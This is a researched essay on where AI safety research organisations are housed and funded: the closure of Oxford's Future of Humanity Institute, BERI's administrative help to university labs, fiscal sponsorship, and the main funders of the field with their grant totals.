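MIRI could turn from mathematics to campaigning without outside approval. FHI, as part of Oxford University, had to go through the Faculty of Philosophy even to hire a junior administrator. MIRI had this freedom because an independent charity is a legal person. It can own money, sign contracts and employ people, and its trustees or directors answer for what it does. A university institute usually has no legal existence of its own. The university employs its staff and holds its money, though it must spend gifts on the purposes it agreed with the donors. The university can also close the institute, and the researchers then have no automatic right to take the unspent money.

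### What each home supplies

To hire someone, an institute typically needs the university's personnel office to grade the post, the department to approve the advertisement, and a panel to interview candidates. At FHI, these panels included faculty from outside the institute, so early recruits had to make sense to conventional academics. According to Sandberg, FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint a senior person whose discipline was not philosophy. Pay also limited hiring. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a journalist's book chapter on the institute, describes a Yale law graduate who started at FHI as an unpaid intern and rose to a junior post that, in Bostrom's words, "would pay next to nothing". A charity's director can make an offer within a week, at any salary the board will defend, which matters when AI companies want the same people.

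A university also makes it hard to dismiss anyone. FHI therefore hired people for two or three years at a time and, by Sandberg's estimate, offered an extension to about 30 per cent of them. He thinks this let the institute take chances on unusual candidates and favoured people who loved the work rather than careerists. It must also have put off some good mid-career academics, since few people with a family will leave a permanent job for a two-year contract. A more serious drawback was that an employer can end an institute staffed this way just by letting the contracts run out.

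University researchers normally need approval from the university's fundraisers before asking a donor for a large gift, partly so that two departments don't pursue the same person. The fundraisers can also bring in money from donors a new charity would have trouble reaching. Bostrom heard that James Martin was planning to pay for research on the future at Oxford, and made his case to the university's development office. Martin gave more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in Oxford's history, and a small part of it started FHI.

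Universities take a share of research money to pay for buildings, accountants and personnel offices, usually stated as a percentage of a project's direct costs. American research universities commonly negotiate overhead rates above 50 per cent with the federal government, while many private foundations refuse to pay more than 10 or 15 per cent. At a rate of 50 per cent, a grant of $1.5 million gives the researchers $1 million and the university $500,000. At 10 per cent, the researchers get about $1.36 million. An independent charity pays nothing to a host, but it has to find its own office, payroll, auditor and insurance, which can cost a small group as much. A low rate can also cause trouble for a university institute. If the overhead does not cover the paperwork, each new grant gives the host's administrators more work without paying for help, so they have a good reason to resist the institute's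 growth.

Universities do worst on speed. One of FHI's administrators invented a unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, which was the effort it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Delay can defeat the purpose of the work. During the first wave of COVID-19, Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project at FHI and wanted to extend it worldwide to warn governments of a second wave. He was offered philanthropic money, but it would have gone partly to outside software engineers, and the university found it too difficult to accept, so the extension never happened.

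In return, an institute can use the university's name. Bostrom wrote in a 2018 poem about Oxford that the "unusual proclivities" of FHI's staff were "shielded from ridicule" there. This mattered a lot when respectable people laughed at the idea of dangerous AI. FHI's researchers spoke to parliamentary committees and the United Nations as Oxford academics. The university also gave FHI access to students, and from 2018 FHI funded doctoral students from law, engineering, clinical medicine and zoology. A charity could have reached them only by offering them jobs.

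Academic freedom is also easier to find at a university. When Cambridge investigated a researcher after many people complained about a blog post, it found that his views, though offensive to many, broke neither the law nor the university's free-speech rules, according to its *Statement on Disciplinary Investigation (Dr Cofnas)*. Staff at a charity have no such rules to rely on unless the trustees adopt some. However, a university's free-speech rules protect individuals and do not oblige it to keep an institute open.

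### FHI's growth and the freeze

In its first decade, FHI had to seek academic grants, which kept its staff under pressure to publish and so kept them recognisable as academics to the philosophers around them. Its tiny team produced 40 journal papers in the 20 months to July 2007.

Open Philanthropy's money removed that pressure. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". The freedom that came with the new money helped researchers but also widened this difference between FHI and the faculty. By its peak, FHI was bigger than the faculty that housed it, and most FHI researchers were not philosophers.

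The terms of the 2018 grant also made FHI more dependent on the faculty. The Oxford Martin School (2018) announced it as a donation of "up to" £13.3 million, the largest in the faculty's history, with £6 million up front and further funds for recruiting staff. FHI could claim much of the money only by hiring, and every hire went through the faculty. Sandberg writes that the faculty had too little administrative capacity to keep up. FHI never spent a large part of the grant.

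Small irritations built up on both sides. University staff criticised FHI staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a later magazine version of Ough's chapter, adds that FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bill. Several former staff told Ough that relations worsened after a new faculty chair took over in 2018.

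In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. It occasionally allowed an appointment after negotiation, but FHI could not replace most of the people who left. The institute asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and former staff say this was badly received. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created the two-year Research Scholars Programme for young researchers, resigned. In his resignation letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Somebody passed the letter to the faculty, and in Bostrom's view this set FHI back administratively by about a year.

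Senior staff considered several solutions. Bostrom could direct the research while a chief executive ran everything else, or FHI could join one of Oxford's colleges, move to the Faculty of Physics or leave the university. Talks with Physics came to nothing, and FHI's staff valued the Oxford name too much to leave. Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. In March 2024 a university IT worker told Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, that FHI was closing and that he would have to return his computer. The institute closed on 16 April.

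### Why Oxford closed it

Oxford has said very little about why it closed FHI. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close the institute. *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, in the student newspaper Cherwell, quotes a spokesperson who called the decision difficult and thanked the research team. Neither statement gives a reason. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. Oxford has not contradicted this second-hand account.

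FHI attributed its closure to bureaucracy. The notice on its website, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*, cites "increasing administrative headwinds", and Sandberg describes a gradual suffocation. The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* gives much the same account. Cherwell gave more space to FHI's reputation. Its headline reflects this with a phrase from Émile Torres, a philosopher who once shared FHI's outlook and became one of its harshest critics. Cherwell also recalled an old email of Bostrom's and the fraud case against the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent supporter of effective altruism.

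In 1996, aged 23, Bostrom sent an email to a transhumanist mailing list in which he asserted that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. In January 2023, after hearing that somebody was searching the archive for embarrassing material, he published the email himself. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he completely repudiated it but left it to others to debate whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups. Many readers thought this made matters worse. His university told The Daily Beast that it condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible". It suspended Bostrom during an investigation and barred him from contacting his colleagues. In August it cleared him, writing in a letter that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. Bostrom chose which parts of the letter to publish, but nobody has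 disputed the outcome.

Bostrom's email cannot have caused the freeze, which began more than two years before he published it. A forum post from early 2023, *Nick Bostrom should step down as Director of FHI*, noted that the faculty "was already concerned" before the apology. Bankman-Fried's fall in late 2022 also came too late to have caused the freeze. It is much harder to tell whether either scandal affected the decision in late 2023 not to renew the contracts. Bostrom says the university told him, when he asked, that the email had played no part. But a faculty already tired of FHI would have found it easier to let the institute go once it had become an embarrassment, and an administrator would have had little reason to admit this.

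The motive for the freeze is also uncertain. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the faculty meant to throttle FHI, and some suspected that it had sabotaged the move to Physics. The chair declined to comment, and the university answered Ough's detailed questions with its standard statement. His sources are therefore mostly on one side, and the magazine that published his shorter account discloses that it receives money from FHI's largest funder. The same facts also fit a more ordinary explanation, that a small humanities office had to run an institute larger than its own faculty, found that the institute ignored its rules, and stopped it from growing. The faculty still listed FHI among its major research centres in its statement for REF 2021, the national assessment of British university research.

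The lack of capacity was at least partly a choice. The same faculty houses the Institute for Ethics in AI, which says it has moved into a new humanities centre built with £185 million from the financier Stephen Schwarzman. In August 2026 the institute was advertising two communications posts on its *Vacancies* page. Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford had announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the faculty, which promised big-picture thinking about AI and had entirely new staff.

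FHI's own staff accept much of the blame. Sandberg writes that they did not invest enough in university politics and several times made serious missteps by misjudging how colleagues elsewhere in Oxford would take a message. They also kept an informal structure after the institute had outgrown it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the administrator who went on to run CSER, wrote that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

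The closest comparison is with the Global Priorities Institute, which studied related questions in the same faculty, employed William MacAskill and outlasted FHI. Ough calls it less zany and more academically legible. Its survival past 2024 suggests the faculty could accept longtermism and effective altruism when they were presented in philosophy and economics papers. The comparison doesn't show how much the scandal mattered, because the Global Priorities Institute had no similar scandal.

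### Four other homes

CHAI fits into its university much better than FHI did. Russell is a senior professor of computer science, and CHAI's researchers publish in the venues computer scientists use to judge one another. The professors who lead it hold posts in their own departments, so they would still have jobs if the centre closed. Doctoral students do much of the research, and the university already has procedures to admit, pay and supervise them. This arrangement narrows the choice of work, because doctoral students need publishable results and a centre made up of professors and students is poorly suited to campaigning for a treaty. University administration is also slow, so CHAI gets outside help from BERI.

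CSER is more like FHI in that it mixes disciplines and relies on grants, but its parent at Cambridge, the Institute for Technology and Humanity, exists to bring disciplines together, so a researcher on volcanoes or nuclear war fits in there. CSER has also taken on teaching, which FHI's researchers never had to do. A master's course ties staff to a timetable and takes time away from research. But it also brings in fees, gives the rest of the university a reason to care about the centre, and makes closure more awkward, since somebody would have to look after the students. Nobody has tested how far this would protect CSER in a serious dispute.

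MIRI is an independent charity, so it doesn't answer to a host university. From 2018 it kept most of its new research private by default, which would have been difficult at a university that judges its staff by their publications. It also promotes a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, and a department could hardly have allowed its philosophers or computer scientists to spend their time on that. MIRI is still constrained by its donors and by American tax law, which limits how much lobbying a charity can do. For many years its independence also hurt its reputation, because academics could dismiss its papers as the work of amateurs.

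GCRI does academic work without being part of a university. Baum and his colleagues work from different places, publish in scholarly journals and choose their subjects without needing a faculty's consent. They also have no students to supervise, and no department pays their salaries between grants. GCRI has stayed small. A university might have helped it grow, though many small university centres have closed when a grant ended.

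An independent charity is protected from the decisions of a host university, but its own leaders can still harm it. If FHI had been a charity, its trustees would have had to deal with Bostrom's weaknesses as a manager. They could have appointed a chief executive without consulting the faculty, but they might also have failed to act, as the boards of founder-led charities often do.

### Where FHI's people and programmes went

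FHI's largest team, the governance programme that Allan Dafoe had started in 2017, left in 2021 and became GovAI. Sandberg says the team wanted to escape restrictions that the faculty's administration had imposed. Outside Oxford, GovAI could keep hiring and raising money while the rest of FHI could not. It lost the university's name, but the move was easier because it already had a reputation of its own and worked in a subject that ministers and companies had begun to take seriously.

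Bostrom now works at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. "Macrostrategy" was FHI's word for the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term future. The initiative registered as a company, with former FHI colleague Toby Newberry as its director, in August 2023, a few months before the faculty decided not to renew FHI's contracts. Bostrom told Ough that he had had enough of academia and was in no hurry to put on "the chains of bondage again".

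His colleague Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, an independent institute in Stockholm with a similarly wide brief. Toby Ord stayed at the university, working on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, which had paid for FHI's first years. Fin Moorhouse, a former research scholar, went to Forethought, which is based in Oxford but has no tie to the university. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company trying to build safe AI. Dozens of other former staff work in AI companies, think tanks and government. Somebody has proposed an "FHI of the West" in Berkeley, but one former member told Sandberg that copying the structure would achieve little without the same rare people and intellectual culture.

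### Signs that a host relationship is failing

FHI's staff saw the danger as early as 2019, when they listed possible threats to the institute's existence in a shared document. Many of them named some kind of administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze. FHI was then near its peak, with a record grant to spend, and could have bargained with the university or left on good terms. Instead, the document stayed private and the administrative problems grew.

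One of the earliest signs that an institute's relationship with its host university is failing is money it cannot spend, though a large balance can look like security. An institute should track how long an approved grant takes to reach its account, and how long a hire takes from the decision to the first day of work. If both get slower as the institute grows, the host is running out of capacity or goodwill. Administrators usually notice before researchers do, but if they make up for the delays with extreme overtime, they hide the problem from the people who might fix it. Tanya Singh, who held several of FHI's senior operations jobs, sometimes worked 22 hours a day to keep it going. When she left in June 2022, the faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours.

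Later signs are more obvious. Routine appointments start to need special negotiation. The strongest team sets up on its own, as GovAI did. The institute loses control of small things, as when FHI became unable to update its own website in 2022. By the time it needs a donor to plead with the vice-chancellor, its ordinary channels have already failed, and the plea may offend the people it needs to persuade.

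Founders who want a university home can ask for a written agreement at the start, while the university is still eager for the money. It can cover who may stop hiring, how quickly a senior official must hear an appeal, and whether the team can take unspent gifts to another department or charity. Donors can insist on the same terms, and they have more leverage before they pay. A university may refuse to let the team take gifts elsewhere, but founders are better off learning this before they hire anyone.

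## Getting administrative help: BERI and fiscal sponsors

A university research group can avoid some of the paperwork if an outside charity does its buying and hiring. Andrew Critch founded BERI in February 2017 to be that charity. Procedures like those that slowed FHI's hiring suit small jobs even less. An academic who wants a programmer for six weeks, or a caterer for next Saturday, may spend longer on the forms than the job would take. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2017) gives a similar reason for funding BERI, which is that academic institutions often find it difficult to spend flexibly on technical, administrative and other help.

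Academic careers make the problem worse, because young researchers need publications and so have little reason to tidy up software for other people or reproduce somebody else's results. In its 2017 grant proposal, BERI pointed out that the same work could be a real achievement for a contractor who wanted a job in industry.

### From application to purchase

In 2023 BERI invited university research groups and individual academics to apply for free help that they would struggle to get through their own universities. New clients can begin with a trial collaboration, which is smaller and more exploratory than its main collaborations.

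A professor who then wants an assistant describes the job, and BERI's staff check that it serves the charity's purpose. In the early days the executive director also considered how much each job mattered and whether the group could get it done without BERI. BERI then signs the contract and pays the wages, while the professor directs the work. Purchases are simpler. BERI itself buys things like computers, software and workshop lunches, and it can give a group an Uber account for travel.

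In spring 2026 BERI's executive director, Elizabeth Cooper, advertised a job of this sort at Jaime Fernández Fisac's robotics laboratory in Princeton. The assistant would work remotely for ten hours a week at $35–50 an hour, initially for six months. Total pay of $9,100 to $13,000 would hardly justify a university's full recruitment procedure. Cooper expected to extend the contract if fundraising went well.

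BERI's services are free, but the assistant's salary still needs funding. Donors sometimes give BERI money for a specific laboratory. Open Philanthropy gave it $59,400 for Anca Dragan's group and $30,000 over three years for Dylan Hadfield-Menell's. Dragan and Hadfield-Menell both co-wrote the off-switch paper. Open Philanthropy also gave BERI $150,000 to set up new collaborations, and later added $70,000 so BERI could take on more groups in 2024.

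University rules also guard against fraud, favouritism and unsafe working conditions, so BERI has to make its own checks. As an outside charity, it cannot appoint anyone to a university post. FHI's director of research hoped in 2017 that Oxford would benefit from BERI's help, but BERI could not lift the faculty's later freeze on FHI's hiring.

### A budget for 18 months

BERI's first jobs were small. CHAI arranged its first workshop at short notice and outside office hours, when Berkeley's staff could not help, so BERI hired an event coordinator. It also lent CHAI a web developer. Smitha Milli, a student who had built and maintained CHAI's website, could then email him requests, which he usually completed the same day.

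The 2017 proposal was for $403,890 to continue such work for a year and a half. Of this, $162,490 was for core staff: a part-time deputy director, a part-time operations manager and a writer on contract. They were needed because Critch was a full-time researcher who wanted to give BERI at most one day a week. The other $241,400 was for CHAI contractors, whose jobs ranged from machine-learning engineering to illustrating papers. Open Philanthropy granted the full amount in July 2017.

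On these figures, BERI needed 67 cents of core staff for every dollar of contractors' work. The core cost was largely fixed, so this would have fallen to 33 cents if BERI had also received the optional $245,810 it listed for additional contract work. A service like this gets cheaper as it adds clients, at least until its staff can't keep up.

BERI wanted 18 months of funding at once because it had only about $50,000, including pledges and a loan, and could not easily recruit people without the funds for at least a year of work. Candidates typically spent about two months on a small project before BERI offered them a longer engagement, and the budget allowed for several trials per role. University groups find such trials hard to arrange. The policy limits the harm from a bad hire to BERI and its clients, but the candidate takes on more of the risk, and some good people won't leave a secure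 job for a two-month trial.

Money soon stopped being BERI's main worry. In 2017 it took in $8.28 million and spent only $0.67 million, according to its tax return in Siviq's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

### What the clients reported

In January 2022 BERI asked 58 people it had worked with how much its help had mattered, and 28 replied. On average they thought that 35 per cent of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened without its help, and that another 54 per cent would have gone ahead more slowly or taken more of their own time and effort. Of the 23 people who answered a question about harm, only one said that BERI had made any project slower or more difficult.

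If the answers are taken at face value, BERI made a difference to almost nine projects in ten, but the true figure is probably lower. BERI chose whom to ask and deliberately favoured recent clients, so 47 of the 58 were people it had helped in 2021. The survey therefore reached few people who had stopped asking for help, and it did not cover applicants BERI had turned down. Satisfied clients may also have been more likely to reply. If the 30 people who did not reply, about half the sample, had all said that BERI made none of their projects possible, the 35 per cent would fall to 17. That assumption is extreme, but nobody knows how they would have answered.

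The average also counts every client equally, however many projects they had, a problem BERI acknowledged in a footnote. If one client had a single project that was impossible without BERI, and another had 20 projects, two of which were impossible without it, the average of 100 per cent and 10 per cent would be 55 per cent. Yet BERI would have made possible only 3 of the 21 projects, or 14 per cent.

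Even candid clients cannot know what would have happened without the help, and people who receive free services have a reason to praise them, though the survey's anonymity weakens that motive a little. The comments are more useful than the percentages. Several people praised BERI for replying quickly and taking little of their time. One complained that after leaving an organisation they no longer qualified for BERI's support and had to move their operations elsewhere. Academics who plan to change jobs may want to ask in advance whether the support would continue after they move.

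### BERI's money and staff

By July 2022 BERI had received about $17 million, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Roughly half was Jaan Tallinn's money, with more than $7 million coming from him directly and more than $1.6 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant rounds mainly for his money. Open Philanthropy gave more than $3.3 million and other donors about $5 million. The remaining $100,000 came from the Future Fund, the charitable arm of Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and BERI later returned it.

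BERI's donors since then are harder to identify. Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists $19.6 million in grants to BERI between 2020 and 2024, about two-thirds of which came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The foundation passes on money for its account holders, and both Coefficient Giving and SFF have used it to pay other groups in the field. BERI's *Transparency* page lists only donors who have given permission.

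In 2024 BERI took in $5.76 million and spent $7.57 million, according to the tax return on Siviq. It ended the year with net assets of $4.31 million, of which donors had restricted $3.42 million to particular purposes. The other $0.89 million would have covered about six weeks of spending. This small reserve is less worrying because most of the spending is on clients' projects, and BERI can stop paying for a project when its money runs out. The reserve would have covered about two years of management and general costs, which were $413,000 in 2024.

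BERI spent $3.73 million on its main collaborations, with groups at seven universities including Berkeley, MIT, Oxford and Cambridge, and just under $200,000 on trial collaborations. Most of the rest, $3.22 million, went on MATS, the training programme for aspiring researchers. Across all its work, BERI spent $1.2 million on travel, nearly three times its management costs.

BERI listed 36 employees on the tax return. According to BERI (2024), its full-time core staff grew from one to two during 2023, so most of the 36 must have worked for clients or on particular projects. The best paid was Anthony Barrett, the co-founder of GCRI, who works on standards for managing AI risk. BERI received $713,000 for work on such standards, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative AI Risk Management Frameworks* (2024).

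BERI's client list has grown quickly. It had 14 university collaborations at the time of the survey and 37 university groups two years later. In spring 2026 Cooper counted more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries, though her figure may include projects outside universities. She also wrote that BERI had "exceeded $8.26M in grants in 2025", but did not make clear whether BERI received this money or paid it out.

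Cooper was then looking for a deputy who would eventually succeed her, on a salary of $110,000–150,000. The job combined accounting, contracts, personnel, legal coordination and compliance in several countries, which she estimated would be five or six jobs at a larger organisation. BERI had just published its first blog post in nearly two years. FHI's experience shows the danger of relying on one overworked administrator, and a group that relies on BERI has reason to ask who would pay its contractors if Cooper fell ill.

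### How fiscal sponsorship works

Unlike BERI's university clients, a researcher with a grant but no institution has no employer or organisational bank account, and many foundations will pay only registered charities. The usual solution is a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and manages money for a project with no charitable status of its own. According to *How to accelerate your new EA organization*, a guide for founders in effective altruism, the main benefit is that a project can start sooner and more cheaply because nobody has to create a new tax-exempt body first. The main drawbacks are cost and some loss of control.

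According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fiscal Sponsorship Is on the Rise*, some sponsors only receive donations and pass them on, while others also manage a project's accounts and personnel. In the comprehensive form, which American lawyers call Model A, the project becomes part of the sponsor. The sponsor owns the project's money and equipment, employs its staff and is liable for its debts, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship*. A supplier with an unpaid bill will ordinarily sue the sponsor rather than the project's leaders. If those leaders campaign for a political candidate, the sponsor risks losing the charitable status on which all its other projects depend.

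A careful sponsor therefore has to be willing to refuse some activities. Ashgro, an American charity that sponsors AI safety projects, hires each project's leader as an employee. According to Ashgro's *FAQs*, it won't support election campaigns and can do only a limited amount to influence legislation. It would suit an independent researcher or a new five-person policy group, but not a group whose main purpose is to get a law passed.

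Fiscal sponsors typically charge 5 to 15 per cent of a project's revenue, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025). Ashgro usually charges 5–10 per cent. Convergence Analysis offers sponsorship for about 7 per cent of spending to programmes that spend at least $100,000 a year, and promises an answer within two weeks of a first call (*Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*). Whether the sponsor charges on revenue or on spending matters if a project ends early. Suppose a donor gives $300,000 and the project closes after spending $100,000. A sponsor charging 7 per cent of spending would collect $7,000, but one charging 7 per cent of revenue may already have collected $21,000.

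Whether a fiscal sponsor is worth its fee depends more on the project's budget than on the exact rate. At 7 per cent, a project that spends $200,000 a year pays $14,000, and it would have trouble buying its own payroll, insurance, accounting and legal advice for that. A project that spends $3 million pays $210,000, which is enough to hire its own operations staff.

### How much money passes through sponsors

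The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names the charity that would receive each grant, so we can count the projects that used a charity run by someone else. The table covers five of these host charities. The sums are recommendations, and some of the money depended on the project raising matching donations.

| Receiving charity | Grants | For its own work | Sum for other projects |
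|---|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | 8 | 0 | $1.61 million |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 5 | 1 | $1.20 million |
| Rethink Priorities | 4 | 2 | $0.90 million |
| BERI | 3 | 0 | $1.23 million |
| Players Philanthropy Fund | 3 | 0 | $0.49 million |

Ashgro's figures include half of a grant it was to share with MIRI. Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, and Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, both sponsor other people's projects alongside their own work. Players Philanthropy Fund is a general sponsor with no special focus on AI.

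BERI's three grants total $1,229,000. The largest, $719,000, was for the Oxford China Policy Lab, and $239,000 of it depended on matching donations. Another $369,000 was to go to the ILINA Program, which trains AI safety researchers in Africa, and $141,000 to BERI's joint work with Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity.

Together the five charities were to receive 20 of the round's 88 grants on behalf of other projects, worth about $5.4 million out of $34.3 million. These figures understate the use of sponsors, because several other charities also received money for outside projects. Epistea, a Czech association, received money for three. A good part of the field, especially its newer and smaller projects, therefore exists legally only as part of a handful of host organisations.

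### Leaving a sponsor

A project that outgrows its sponsor has to find or create another charity to receive its money, because the sponsor cannot simply give charitable funds to the people who run the project. Staff need new contracts, and donors may have to agree to the transfer of grants they restricted. Under the terms in *Fiscal Sponsorship Overview* (2026), which the design charity Superbloom wrote for projects it hosts, the sponsor also owns any intellectual property a Model A project creates unless the two agree otherwise in writing. A team that leaves could find that its old sponsor owns its software, or even its name.

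MATS is a large and apparently orderly example. BERI sponsored it until 2024, when MATS began to operate as an independent charity. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists the payments that followed. BERI sent $1,000 on 29 January 2024, perhaps to test the new account, and $499,000 four days later. Two payments of $500,000 came in May and June, and another $450,000 in March 2025. The transfers totalled $1.95 million over more than 13 months. BERI's accounts for 2024 also show more than $1.5 million of spending on MATS besides the grants, so BERI seems to have kept paying some of the programme's bills while the new charity took over.

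MATS's departure also explains much of the fall in BERI's assets that year. When a sponsor loses its biggest project, it loses that project's contribution to shared costs, and the remaining clients may have to pay more. MATS had good reason to leave, since a sponsor charging even 5 per cent would have taken about $590,000 of the single $11.8 million payment that MATS received from Coefficient Giving in July 2025.

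### If the sponsor fails

A Model A project is vulnerable if its sponsor runs out of money. The sponsor holds the project's cash in its own bank account and employs the project's staff, so their wages stop if it can't pay them. The project isn't a separate legal person and may not be able to sue for its balance. The law requires a charity to spend restricted gifts on the purposes their donors chose, but a sponsor in difficulty may already have spent the money on its own rent and salaries, and a legal right to it is then worth little. The San Francisco Parks Alliance, which held money for dozens of neighbourhood groups, collapsed in 2025 after spending millions of dollars of restricted gifts on other things.

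A lawsuit over one project can also endanger a sponsor's other projects. For example, a sponsor might have $500,000 of its own and hold $4 million for 20 projects when a court orders it to pay $1 million for something one project did. Its own money would cover half. Whether the plaintiff can collect from gifts made for the other projects depends on state law and the terms of each gift, and the sponsor may have to stop paying all 20 projects until its lawyers have an answer. If a sponsor of many small AI safety projects failed, they would all need new hosts at the same time, and the remaining hosts might not have room for them.

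The most common danger is that a sponsor spends its clients' money. If its accounts show much less cash than it owes to restricted purposes, it may have been doing so. At the end of 2024, BERI had $3.71 million in cash and savings against $3.42 million in restricted funds, so it narrowly passed this rough test. Year-end accounts appear many months late, however, so a client with a lot at stake should ask for recent figures.

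The agreement can give some protection if it states who owns the work and how quickly the sponsor must release the balance to another charity. A project can also split its money between two sponsors. The Eisenstat Research Program, a recipient in SFF's 2025 round, has agreements with both MIRI and Ashgro, and each was to receive half of its $593,000. Two sponsors mean twice the paperwork, though, and a very small team uses a sponsor partly to avoid paperwork. It may do better to ask its donors to pay in instalments, so that the sponsor holds less of its money at any one time.

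## Finding money: who pays, how much, and how concentrated it is

For most of its history, the field had very few donors. It has more now, but Coefficient Giving alone supplied roughly 70 per cent of what the main AI safety grantmakers gave away in 2025, and it will probably supply more than half in 2026.

### From private patrons to institutional funders

In the 2000s, an institute typically depended on one or two rich people who liked its founder's ideas. MIRI relied on the Atkinses, and FHI relied on James Martin. Such donors could fund work on a hunch, which suited a subject with no track record, but people with good ideas who didn't know a donor had nowhere to apply for money.

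FLI's 2015 grant competition gave such people somewhere to apply. Elon Musk gave $10 million for it, more than FHI received from all its donors in its first eleven years. By 2018, Open Philanthropy was promising more than $10 million to FHI alone.

It has grown much faster since then. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and building the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion on track for 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. It has also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. That grant is slightly more than all the other funders in the table below gave in total in 2025.

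Jaan Tallinn has been the field's other steady backer. Since 2019 he has given largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide from Manifund, a platform for funding small projects, lists SFF's annual totals as $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. The total rose to $64 million in 2026, when Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder.

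Cryptocurrency brought in donors whose fortunes could be made and lost within months. During the 2021 boom, an anonymous supporter gave MIRI $15.6 million. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave MIRI about $4 million that year and gave FLI more than a hundred times as much.

### Buterin's gift and FLI's grants

The gift to FLI, mostly in the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu, is usually valued at about $665 million, but FLI seems to have realised less. The profile *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* on InfluenceWatch, a website about advocacy groups, lists revenue of $549.5 million for 2021, up from $482,479 the year before. Even if all of the 2021 revenue came from Buterin, it is about 17 per cent below $665 million. The most likely reason is that the coin's price fell before FLI could sell, since selling that much of a thinly traded coin at once would push the price down.

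The Future of Life Institute (FLI) ended 2021 with assets of $537.1 million. Buterin attached no conditions to his gift, and FLI describes it as partly an endowment that helps guarantee its independence. But its tax filings on ProPublica show total assets of only $6.35 million in 2024. A related body presumably holds the rest, because FLI reports that "funds functioning as an endowment" covered the gap between its income and spending in 2025.

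FLI has been cautious in granting out this fortune. In July 2021 it announced a $25 million programme with Buterin's money, which included fellowships for doctoral students and young researchers. In 2024 it spent $17 million, of which about $8.3 million (49 per cent) went on grants to other organisations. American law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5 per cent of their assets each year, which would be $27 million on FLI's 2021 assets. The rule does not apply to FLI because it is a public charity. Related bodies may have made further grants.

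FLI's eight grants for 2025 totalled $7.08 million, according to Manifund. The largest were $2.3 million to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, $1.95 million to IASEAI, an association for safe and ethical AI, and $1 million to the media company HITRECORD. FLI now accepts unsolicited requests only from people who make videos and other media about AI, and it has paused its doctoral fellowship while it reassesses the programme. Technical researchers, who could apply to FLI's 2015 competition, now have little to apply for there.

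FLI's grantmaking has also embarrassed it. In January 2023, Swedish journalists revealed that FLI had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by a far-right newspaper. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said that FLI learned of the newspaper's views only during later checks and then immediately withdrew the offer.

### Who gives now

Manifund's bulletin of 1 November 2026 covers thirteen funders. The sums below are in millions of dollars, and a dash means the bulletin has no figure for that year.

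| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Open to general applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Funder and adviser, mostly with Moskovitz and Tuna's money | 409 | 1,000 | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | Charity that owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | 60 | 200 | No |
| Macroscopic | Swiss charity that also invests | 30 | 100 | No |
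| Astralis Foundation | Pool of more than a dozen donors | – | 100 | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds for Tallinn, and in 2026 Moskovitz | 35 | 64 | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | New grant rounds for several donors | 0 | 45 | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Pooled fund for urgent gaps | 15 | 40 | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation | 10 | 20 | No |
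| BlueDot Impact | Training group that also makes small grants | 0 | 11 | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | German investor Jan Beckers's fund | – | 10 | Yes |
| Manifund | Platform for donors and regranting | 6 | 8 | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Yes |
| **Total** | | **566** | **1,852** | |

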